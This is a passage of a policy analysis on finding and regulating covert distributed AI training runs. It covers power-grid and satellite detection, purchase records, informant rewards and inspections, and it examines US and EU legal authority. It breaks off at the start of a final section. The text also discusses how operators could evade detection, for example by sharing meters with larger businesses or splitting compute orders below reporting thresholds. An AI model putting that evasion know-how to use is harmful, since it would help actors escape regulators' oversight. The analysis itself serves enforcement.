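In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight treaty proposals into three tasks: controlling the chips inspectors know about, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to keep working as a treaty's compute limit falls, though at greater expense. They think the third would fail first, because it gets harder with each reduction as smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

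By one account of Epoch AI's data, the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, about 1.1 million are probably in China. The rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners.

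### Satellite images and heat

NVIDIA rates an H100 at 700 watts, so 16 of them draw about 11 kW. The rest of the servers' hardware brings the total to roughly 16 kW, and cooling brings it to 26 kW, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). The table compares this with larger and smaller electricity users.

| | Average load | Equivalent in US households | H100s it could run |
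|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | 100 MW | about 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| Smallest facility that satellites reliably reveal | 10 MW | about 8,300 | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Site with 16 H100s | 26 kW | about 22 | 16 |
| Household | 1.2 kW | 1 | none |

The 10 MW figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who warn that satellite surveillance may fail below it. Analysts recognise a data centre from above mainly by its cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that images are unlikely to show whether the building is used for AI, and that analysts may confuse it with other industrial buildings. If the 34 sites in Rahman's simulated run of 10²⁵ FLOP drew 26 kW each, they would use about 0.9 MW in total, less than a tenth of the 10 MW figure.

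Infrared images add another clue, because a data centre runs day and night and its temperature changes little. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Infrared is much less promising for finding a 16-chip site, because nearly all the electricity a building uses ends up as heat, and about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average.

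Satellites are therefore useful mainly for finding very large hidden sites. Parshall calculates that a single site would need about 20,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, and would draw 32 MW. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, and an AI inspectorate could do the same.

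### Small sites on the power grid

Rahman wrote in his study that nodes below the monitoring threshold would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". Parshall disputed the claim about electrical detection later in 2026.

The United States has around 200,000 feeders, the power lines that run from local substations toward customers. Each typically carries about 6 MW on three wires. A 16-chip site would account for about 1% of the load on one wire at peak times and 3–5% when daytime demand is lowest.

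Utilities generally have a monitor at the start of each feeder to protect it from overloads. Parshall estimates that these monitors are accurate to within 6 to 18 kW, so a sudden change of 26 kW should show up if nothing else changes at the same time. During the day, other loads usually change too. At one meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW. At night, the site's 26 kW change would be seven to eight times the background noise.

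Utilities can remove much of this noise by energy balancing, which means subtracting the power recorded by meters further down a line from the power entering it. The remainder is unexplained load. In data from the Caltech campus, a 26 kW jump would be five to seven times the noise, even during the day. However, those readings came from billing meters. Parshall found no public recordings from the protective monitors on feeders, so he has not measured how precisely those monitors register changes.

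A simpler test is to look for buildings that use a lot of electricity around the clock. A building's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. It is about 0.5 for a typical business, which closes at night, and close to 1 for a site that trains continuously. Among buildings with an average load of 50 kW or more, Parshall counted those with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. He found 6 among 796 buildings with measured data, and about 8 among 492,000 in a national model. If the measured sample were representative, about 3,700 buildings nationwide would exceed 0.9. Inspectors could visit that many, but a single 16-chip site draws only about 25 kW, half the minimum for Parshall's count, and the number of ordinary buildings with a similar load and load factor could be quite different.

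Homes are easier to rule out. A 16-chip site would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that typically serves a group of houses, and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

Utilities have found hidden loads as small as a 16-chip site. Sacramento's utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW and gave the lists to police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to trace the stolen power, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%. This is the best evidence that a utility can find thousands of loads of this size, although theft creates a mismatch between meters that would not appear if a site paid for its power.

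Energy balancing and load factors cannot expose a small site that shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that inspectors cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone. They can therefore use an unusual reading to decide where to look, if the law lets them, but they still have to visit the building.

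### What covert bitcoin mining suggests

Bitcoin mining is a useful comparison because it also uses specialised chips that run continuously. China banned it in 2021. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimate each country's share of world mining from the internet addresses of miners who join public mining pools. Their estimate for China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then rose to about 22% in September. An industry of that size could hardly have been rebuilt in a month, and the researchers concluded that many miners had probably continued in secret. The internet data had therefore missed almost all of a large national industry that was still operating.

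Electricity records have worked better against miners. In 2018 the utility in Chelan County, Washington, found high-consumption mines in people's homes by watching for sustained increases in power use. It disconnected or fined customers who exceeded the capacity of their connection, because overloaded equipment can fail. A utility has no such reason to look for a training site whose operator pays the bills and stays within the connection's capacity, so a regulator would probably have to require the search.

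The comparison with bitcoin mining may make hidden training look easier to sustain than it is. Thousands of unrelated people can mine bitcoin, and catching one does not endanger the others. The sites in a secret training run share an owner, exchange data and depend on the same staff or suppliers, so finding one may expose the rest. AI chips are also expensive enough that governments are considering tracking each one. However, a private training run can be harder to detect in one respect, because it need not leave a record outside its own network, as miners do when they join a public pool.

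### Why internet traffic reveals little

Internet companies can measure how much data a building exchanges and with which addresses. Most traffic is encrypted, so they cannot tell whether it contains model updates, video or backups. The exchanges can also be infrequent. Kryś and colleagues point out that INTELLECT-1's were 38 minutes apart.

The volume of traffic is also ordinary. Rahman's simulated sites can pass 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic each, while the average American home connection can upload 57 Mbit/s. Searching all internet traffic for training sites would therefore intrude on many people and probably find little. Traffic records are more useful once inspectors have found a site, because the addresses the site communicated with could lead them to others.

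### Purchases and financial records

Anyone who trains a model in secret has to pay for chips, premises and staff. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $441 million, and thinks officials could easily detect purchases of that size by private companies in market economies. Investigators could audit organisations they suspect of buying undisclosed hardware.

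Recent smuggling cases are a reason to be less confident. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Journalists or officials learned of these deals only after the networks had moved large sums. The simulated 10²⁵ FLOP run needs $31 million of hardware, or about $900,000 for each of its 34 sites. Many ordinary businesses spend $900,000 on equipment.

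*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, and that their suppliers' records could also reveal hidden facilities. These records are more likely to reveal a large site than two or three servers in a rented building. Financial investigation is probably most useful for connecting sites, because a company that paid for equipment at one address may have paid for it at others.

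### Rewards for insiders

A secret run spread over many places needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of those people could report it. MIRI argues that an evader would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and could not rely on everyone to stay silent. Rahman's simulation requires far fewer nodes, with 34 in his cheapest configuration for 10²⁵ FLOP and 4,706 for 10²⁶. A handful of trusted people might maintain 34 sites, but 4,706 would need a large workforce. A technician might also install servers without knowing what they were for.

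The usual model for rewarding informants is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays them 10–30% of the penalties resulting from their information. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a similar programme at BIS, the US export-control agency. People of any nationality could report violations anonymously, though BIS could require a name before paying a reward. The agency would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. The informant would receive 10–30% of any fine BIS collected.

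The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The site's latest entry for the Senate's version is "Held at the desk", which means the House has received it but taken no further action. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

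The bill would help find smuggled chips. But it covers export violations, not training, so someone who reported a secret run on chips that had never left the United States would get nothing. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training. It would need a better source of money than fines under existing AI laws. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, which would give an informant at most $300,000. If the law allowed the state to seize the hardware and pay 10–30% of its value, an informant who exposed a $31 million network could receive $3 million to $9 million.

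Rewards are more awkward in a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could pay people who report secret projects, but acknowledge that this may look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. They also hope that some people will come forward because they fear what the project might produce.

### Inspections and intelligence work

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where a country may be breaking a treaty. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so Rahman overstates the precedent when he says they took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Because the inspectors visited declared bases, the treaty is better evidence that rivals will admit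 each other's inspectors than that inspectors can find a secret site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer legal model. It lets members request short-notice "challenge inspections" of any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that no government has ever used this power. An AI treaty that depended on challenge inspections would need members willing to request them, and that willingness may be harder to secure than the legal right.

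Inspectors could also choose buildings at random from a list of plausible ones. If there are N buildings and k of them contain hidden sites, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly:

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

With 100,000 buildings, this comes to about 600 inspections if there are 500 hidden sites, 8,400 if there are 34, and 78,000 if there are only two. The example assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always recognises the site. For sites that share a meter with a larger business, Parshall finds that many scenarios would require about as many inspections as OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, performs each year (roughly 30,000). A large country could afford that to enforce a treaty it considered vital, but would be unlikely to spend as much on a reporting rule like SB 53.

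Inspectors would make far fewer wasted visits if intelligence agencies gave them leads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes sting operations, in which agents pose as members of a secret project to find researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to supply it. An AI treaty could also bar each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar monitoring, as arms-control treaties have done since SALT I.

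### Rahman's ratings of six countermeasures

Rahman rates how well six measures would work against states and against everyone else. The ratings are his own judgement, which he supports with his simulator and short arguments but not with trials.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
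| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Limits on internet speed rate highly as a measure against private groups because slow connections make training much more expensive. In the simulator, the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. But evaders could use the same connections as everyone else, so a government would have to slow the whole country's internet.

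Whistleblower programmes rate low against states because one country cannot easily reward or protect someone inside another government's secret project. Their high rating against private groups seems right for a training run with thousands of sites but generous for one with 34. The medium rating for inspections against states is also generous, because no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

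The table leaves out power monitoring. Parshall's results suggest it would deserve at least a medium rating against private groups in a country with good electricity meters. The rating against states should be lower, because a state that controls its own utilities could withhold or falsify the data.

### How the risk of discovery adds up

Even if each site is unlikely to be found, the risk for the whole network can be high. Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance of discovery in a year and the sites' chances are independent of one another. With n sites operating for t years, the chance that investigators find at least one is:

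1 − 0.995^(n × t)

For 500 sites, that is about 92% in the first year. The table uses the same assumption for the numbers of sites in Rahman's cheapest configurations.

| Training compute | Sites | At least one found in a year | At least one found in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 16% | 29% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Discovery is therefore close to certain for a network that exceeds California's threshold, but not for one that exceeds only the EU's. Rules that force an evader to use more sites make discovery more likely. If Rahman's memory limit raised the number of sites from 34 to 170, the chance of a discovery within two years would rise from 29% to 82%.

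The 0.5% yearly risk of a site being found is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. The assumption that sites are found independently is even weaker, because one organisation would probably choose, equip and run all its sites in much the same way. A search method would then tend to work on all of them or none. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the authorities' methods suit these sites poorly, leaving each with a 0.05% yearly risk, and a 10% chance that they suit them well, raising the risk to 4.55%. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one of 500 sites in a year drops from 92% to about 30%. Using several unrelated methods, such as power readings, tips from staff and purchase records, makes it less likely that all will fail together.

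### Whether one discovery exposes the rest

If each of 500 sites has a 0.5% chance of being found in a year, the authorities would expect to find two or three annually. Closing those would remove about half a percent of the evader's computing, and a run using Decoupled DiLoCo would continue without them.

The authorities need the first site they find to lead them to others. MIRI and Rahman both expect that an inspection might uncover evidence linking one node to the whole network. If half of discovered sites led to the rest, the yearly chance of exposing the 500-site network would be 71% instead of 92%. If only one in ten did, it would be 22%.

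These odds depend partly on what inspectors do next. Closing the site immediately would warn the operator and give it time to remove evidence elsewhere. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. Investigators would first have to trace payments, staff and connections, and they would need legal authority to do this at places where they have not yet found chips.

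## Legal powers and limits

Investigators need legal authority to demand payment records, read electricity meters or enter a building, and constitutional rights limit how they may use it. Courts have yet to rule on a training run split across many computers. The closest judgments concern cannabis growers, phone records, bank deposits and cryptocurrency. These are settled law on those subjects, but applying them to AI training means arguing by analogy.

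### Mandatory reporting in the United States

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies section 705 of the Act as the main provision behind the order. President Trump revoked the order, but the Act remained, so a later president could try to impose similar duties without a new law.

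Section 705 lets the president demand reports, require record-keeping, take sworn testimony and inspect "premises or property". It applies to any person, so it could reach cloud companies and the owners of undeclared clusters as well as developers. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and establish that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine would be trivial for an organisation with $31 million of hidden hardware, but the prison term might deter its managers.

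At a 2024 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a member from South Carolina called the order's use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited the attorneys general of 20 states. Critics argued that a law about production cannot support safety rules and that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues find both arguments weak, because section 705 does not require an emergency and they regard safety testing as part of manufacturing. They are more concerned about the order's indefinite duration, because earlier governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry.

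On that reasoning, a one-time survey requiring owners to declare their AI chips would have a stronger legal basis than a requirement for continuing reports on every training run. It would also be more useful against undeclared sites, because an owner who wilfully ignored it would commit an offence even if nobody could show what the chips were computing.

The Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. That date was set in a stopgap funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), which took effect as law in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the provisions exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not among them. Section 705 gives the president its powers for two years after the Act lapses, but the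 expiry clause appears to end section 705 itself, so lawyers could disagree about what remains. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend the Act to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Title I of the Act might in theory support a licensing scheme, in which the government allocated scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions. Bullock and colleagues call this unprecedentedly aggressive. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* after the defence secretary threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. He writes that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus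 pandemic. He adds that courts are sceptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. Reporting duties are easier to defend than licensing because they are far less coercive.

Other existing powers cover only part of the problem. Export controls apply only to transfers abroad or to a foreign person, funding conditions bind only those who take federal money, and the Federal Trade Commission can study an industry but is unlikely to license it. The administration's June 2026 order on frontier models created a voluntary framework, but a compulsory one would need authority from an existing statute or a new law, according to Just Security.

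The government can put strong pressure on companies it knows about. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes a sudden federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This pressure does nothing about an organisation that has never declared itself. A statute that named cloud companies and chip owners and authorised inspections would be a much sounder basis for oversight.

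### What the EU AI Office may demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does have a statute behind it. Its powers increase in steps:

1. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a model.
2. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request the provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
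3. If that is not enough, *Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, allows the office to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
4. The Commission can require the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
5. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

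Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces wording that also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate possible systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office does not have to wait for answers to prove inadequate first. A 2026 implementing regulation from the European Commission supplements the rules on evaluations and fines.

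These powers suit a company that trains one model in several data centres. The office could ask for the total compute, the list of sites and the logs that connect them. But Articles 91 and 92 are directed at the provider of a known model, and they give the office no general power to demand customer records from every cloud company or to search a building for chips. EU competition law, by contrast, lets Commission officials enter business premises and copy records.

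The Act also may not cover a model that is never released, because its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. An organisation that trained a model secretly could argue that it had done neither. The Act's recitals weaken that argument if the organisation uses the model to supply a product or service, or in ways that affect people's rights. The argument would be stronger if the organisation used the model purely for internal research.

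### Entering business premises

American inspectors already visit workplaces without evidence that a particular owner has broken the law. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, even though a statute authorised the inspection. But they can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as random selection within an industry.

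If Congress authorised inspections for hidden AI chips, officials could probably use the same procedure. They could list buildings with large, constant electricity use, select some at random and ask a judge for warrants. Section 705's power to inspect premises would probably be subject to the same constitutional limit. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, including firearms and mining. Registered AI data centres might one day be treated the same way, but an ordinary warehouse would not.

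A warrant aimed at one suspect normally requires probable cause, and courts have not set a percentage for it. If only 3% of a classifier's alarms are correct, as in the example of 100,000 monitored chips, a single alarm should not be enough to establish it. But judges might not calculate it that way. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed police to rely on a drug-detection dog that had performed well in controlled tests. An official could similarly cite a classifier's 98% accuracy without mentioning how rare secret training is. A good statute would require the warrant application to state the expected share of false alarms.

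### Homes with gaming cards

Homes have much stronger protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and found heat consistent with lamps for growing cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, and that the government needs a warrant when it uses technology that is not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home. Scanning homes for hot graphics cards would be almost identical. Thermal cameras that plug into phones are now cheap, so a government might argue that the technology has come into general use, but that argument would be a weak basis for a national search.

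*Kyllo* does not settle whether officials may take infrared images of a warehouse. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and satellite images of industrial sites seem closer to that case than to *Kyllo*. But the Court left open whether the government would need a warrant to use more revealing technology.

The leading case on electricity data is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2018. Naperville, Illinois, recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search, because the readings can reveal when people are at home and what they are doing. But it held that the search was reasonable, because the city was running its power grid and not looking for crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings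 were more frequent or police had easier access to the data.

A 400-watt card running all day would add about a third to the average American household's electricity use. That would probably show up in such readings, but so would an electric heater or someone working from home. An authority that searched everyone's readings for signs of AI training would not have the purpose that led the court to uphold Naperville's programme. It would probably need a warrant for each home, although the judgment binds federal courts in only three states.

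Older rulings are more favourable to investigators. In 2012 another federal appeals court enforced a drug agency's subpoena for power records from three homes, so a narrow request about an existing suspect is easier to defend than a search of a whole city. State law can be stricter. In 2025 a California court found that Sacramento's utility had broken a state privacy law by giving customer lists to police. Monitoring electricity use at the feeder, where the use of many buildings is combined, would raise fewer objections than monitoring individual meters.

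### Customer records in the cloud

The best precedent for requiring reports from cloud companies is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that customers have no constitutional privacy right in a bank's records of their accounts. By analogy, Congress could require cloud companies to report who rented which chips and for how long.

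*Shultz* supports less than this comparison suggests. The Court did not decide the depositors' privacy objection to domestic cash reports, because none had shown that a bank would report their transactions. Two justices in the majority also warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions. A report on customers who rent hundreds of H100s resembles a report on large cash deposits, but lowering the threshold to a dozen chips would cover ordinary businesses and weaken the comparison.

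*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limits the rule that people lose their privacy rights in whatever they give a company. The police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records from his network operators. The Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant, because the records gave a detailed account of his life and phones create them automatically. The Court left the rule in place for bank records. Total chip-hours seem much more like bank records than location records. Second-by-second signals from inside a rented machine reveal more, and the customer's code and data more still, so officials should expect to need a warrant for those.

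A reporting law should give cloud companies a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for records before they must comply. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and punish owners who refused, because it gave hotels no such chance. Cloud companies would probably be entitled to the same opportunity.

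European law is stricter about records of communications. Since 2014 the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that make telecoms companies keep traffic and location data about everyone. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to order this for a limited period if their country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. Governments can also order targeted retention to fight serious crime.

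A law that required recording every building's internet connections to find model updates would come close to what the Court has rejected, and a general fear that someone might be training a model would probably not justify it. The Court's judgments do not directly forbid requiring a cloud company to record customer codes, chip types and hours, which are a different kind of data. Where customers are individuals, data-protection law would still require the company to limit what data it collected and how long it kept them.

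### Who answers for a volunteer network

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority "or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, covers models given away free. The words "other body" may cover a group that has never registered as a company.

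Under the European Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a joint project is usually the provider, though the collaboration itself may be, depending on the facts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For a run like Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate for provider is whoever ran the validator and released the model.

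The provider of such a model can have legal duties even if the model is well below the systemic-risk threshold. According to a European Commission summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training Covenant-72B took almost five times that much compute. If someone offered it in the EU, its provider would have some duties, though fewer if the model was open-source.

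The guidelines are less strict for networks that improve an existing model. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a published model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a network could therefore use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning without anyone in it becoming a provider on that basis.

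A volunteer who lends one gaming card for 100 days supplies about one part in 23,000 of the computing for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The volunteer does not choose the data, release the model or put their name on it, so they are very unlikely to be its provider under the AI Act. The threshold in California's SB 53 is based on the computing that a person has used or intends to use, so the volunteer would fall far below it.

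The answer may change if the volunteer also helps to govern the network. Many blockchain projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which people who hold digital tokens vote on decisions. Ooki DAO ran a trading service that its founders had transferred from a company to token holders, partly hoping to escape regulation. The US commodities regulator sued the DAO and delivered the court papers through the website's chat box and an online forum. A federal judge accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association and could be sued. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website.

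Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so the judgment is weak authority on disputed points. It also did not make every token holder pay. In a separate case over stolen funds, another federal judge let customers argue that holders of the same project's voting tokens were partners, who can be personally liable for a partnership's debts. A volunteer who is paid in voting tokens might therefore face a legal risk that someone who only lends a graphics card does not.

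The litigation over Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin, shows where this approach may fail. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the software that nobody could alter or control, because they were not anyone's property. In 2025 a jury nevertheless convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

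A regulator trying to stop a training network would have an easier task than the Treasury in one respect, because training needs working machines and every machine has an owner who can switch it off. The table applies these cases to the volunteer. All rows except the first and third rest mainly on analogy.

| What the volunteer does | Likely legal position | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lends a card but has no vote | Not the provider or developer | Definitions in the AI Act and SB 53 |
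| Lends a card and votes on the run | Possibly a member of an association or a partner | Ooki DAO and the related customer lawsuit |
| Coordinates the run and releases the model | Probably the provider | AI Act and Commission guidelines |
| Keeps the card running after a valid order to stop | Responsible for disobeying, if the order covers individuals | No close precedent |

People harmed by a model might also sue its makers without relying on a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat a very large amount of training compute as one sign that harm was foreseeable. That evidence would count more against an organiser who planned the whole run than against a volunteer who saw only one small part.

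The simplest solution is a statute that assigns responsibility to whoever sets the training objective, admits participants or combines the updates. It could also require a network to register at least one representative before it passes a set size. The law would then need to require only that volunteers stop when they receive a clear order. If software performed all the coordinating roles and nobody could change it, officials could regulate only the machines' owners.

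### Proving that several jobs were one run

To enforce a run threshold, a regulator must prove that the computing at different sites belonged to one training run, that the combined compute exceeded the limit, and that the defendant was responsible. Network records, payments and matching copies of the model can connect the sites. In the United States, an administrative fine or civil claim usually requires showing only that the allegation is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

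A run threshold applies to the total compute used in a training run, so the regulator need not show why the developer divided the work. Intent matters if the law also makes it an offence to structure compute, which means dividing the work to stay below a threshold. No major AI law does so yet. The natural model is the offence of structuring cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how much can depend on a law's wording. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the transactions was illegal. Congress changed the law that year. Prosecutors must now prove that a person split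 transactions to avoid a report, but not that the person knew this was a crime.

Suppose cloud companies had to report orders of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and a customer placed eleven orders of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with different companies, for a total of just over 10²⁶. The order sizes would look suspicious, but a shortage of available chips could explain them. Messages about the reporting threshold would be much stronger evidence that the customer was deliberately avoiding the rule, as would records showing that the customer cancelled a larger order and divided it after hearing about the rule.

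Banking rules offer an easier method that does not require proof of intent. A bank must add up a customer's cash transactions in a day if it knows that they are by or for the same person. A cloud company could similarly add up each customer's orders over a year, though a regulator would still have to combine the totals from different companies. The structuring offence could then be kept for customers who used false names or front companies to prevent their orders from being added together.

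### Sites and people in different countries

The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. If a company trained a model in Texas and Singapore and offered it in France, the Commission could demand to know the total compute used in training. But if the company trained the model on chips in France and released it only elsewhere, the Act's main duties for providers might not apply. The Act is unhelpful for finding hidden training sites because these duties depend more on where the customers are than on where the chips are.

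American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. Section 705 allows a court to enforce a subpoena wherever in the country a person lives, is found or does business. A court could therefore enforce one against a foreign company with an American office, but not against an anonymous group with machines abroad.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or similar order, even if they store it in another country. Under EU data-protection law, a foreign court's order is not in itself enough to justify sending personal data abroad. A provider with European data centres could therefore face conflicting duties. Neither law gives American officials access to servers that a secretive organisation runs for itself in Europe.

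When a case extends into another country, investigators would normally ask that country's government for help. Treaties on criminal assistance often let a country refuse if the conduct would not be a crime there, and few laws mention compute structuring. Countries that want to enforce a common compute limit should therefore adopt similar offences and agree in advance to share customer reports. Authorities can reach individuals more easily than networks. In 2024, for example, a Dutch court convicted a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash who lived in the Netherlands, although the service had users all over the world.

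### Publishing code for distributed training

Developers can publish the software for a training network without training a large model themselves. In the United States, that publication has some protection as free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It held that the government can restrict what code does more readily than the ideas it expresses.

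A law requiring approval for large training runs would probably survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a ban on publishing DiLoCo software. The approval law would regulate what people do with computers, whether or not they publish anything, while an order that stops publication in advance must meet a much stricter test. Export controls would do little to restrict the software because, as Bullock and colleagues note, they generally do not cover software already available to the public.

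AI companies may also claim that training is a form of expression. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices about what an algorithm shows users are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The claim is strongest when a government tries to dictate a model's values, and much weaker against a duty to report how many chips a company used.

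Requirements to report opinions carry more legal risk than requirements to report facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech. Requiring a company to report how dangerous it thinks its model might be is closer to that law than requiring it to report total FLOP.

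MIRI's proposal to restrict research into more efficient training would face the most serious free-speech objection of any measure considered here. A treaty would not remove that objection, because American courts do not let the government use a treaty to override constitutional rights.

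## What to do about training that monitoring cannot reach

Chip records, inspections and legal powers will still miss some training. The most likely to escape oversight are a hidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs only a few hundred chips, and a publicly visible volunteer network that nobody controls. A government can leave its rules much as they are, drop compute thresholds, tighten its control of hardware, regulate something other than training runs, or prepare for models trained without oversight. It can combine most of these options, but they compete for money and political support, and each is based on a different view of where the danger lies.

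### Changing little for now

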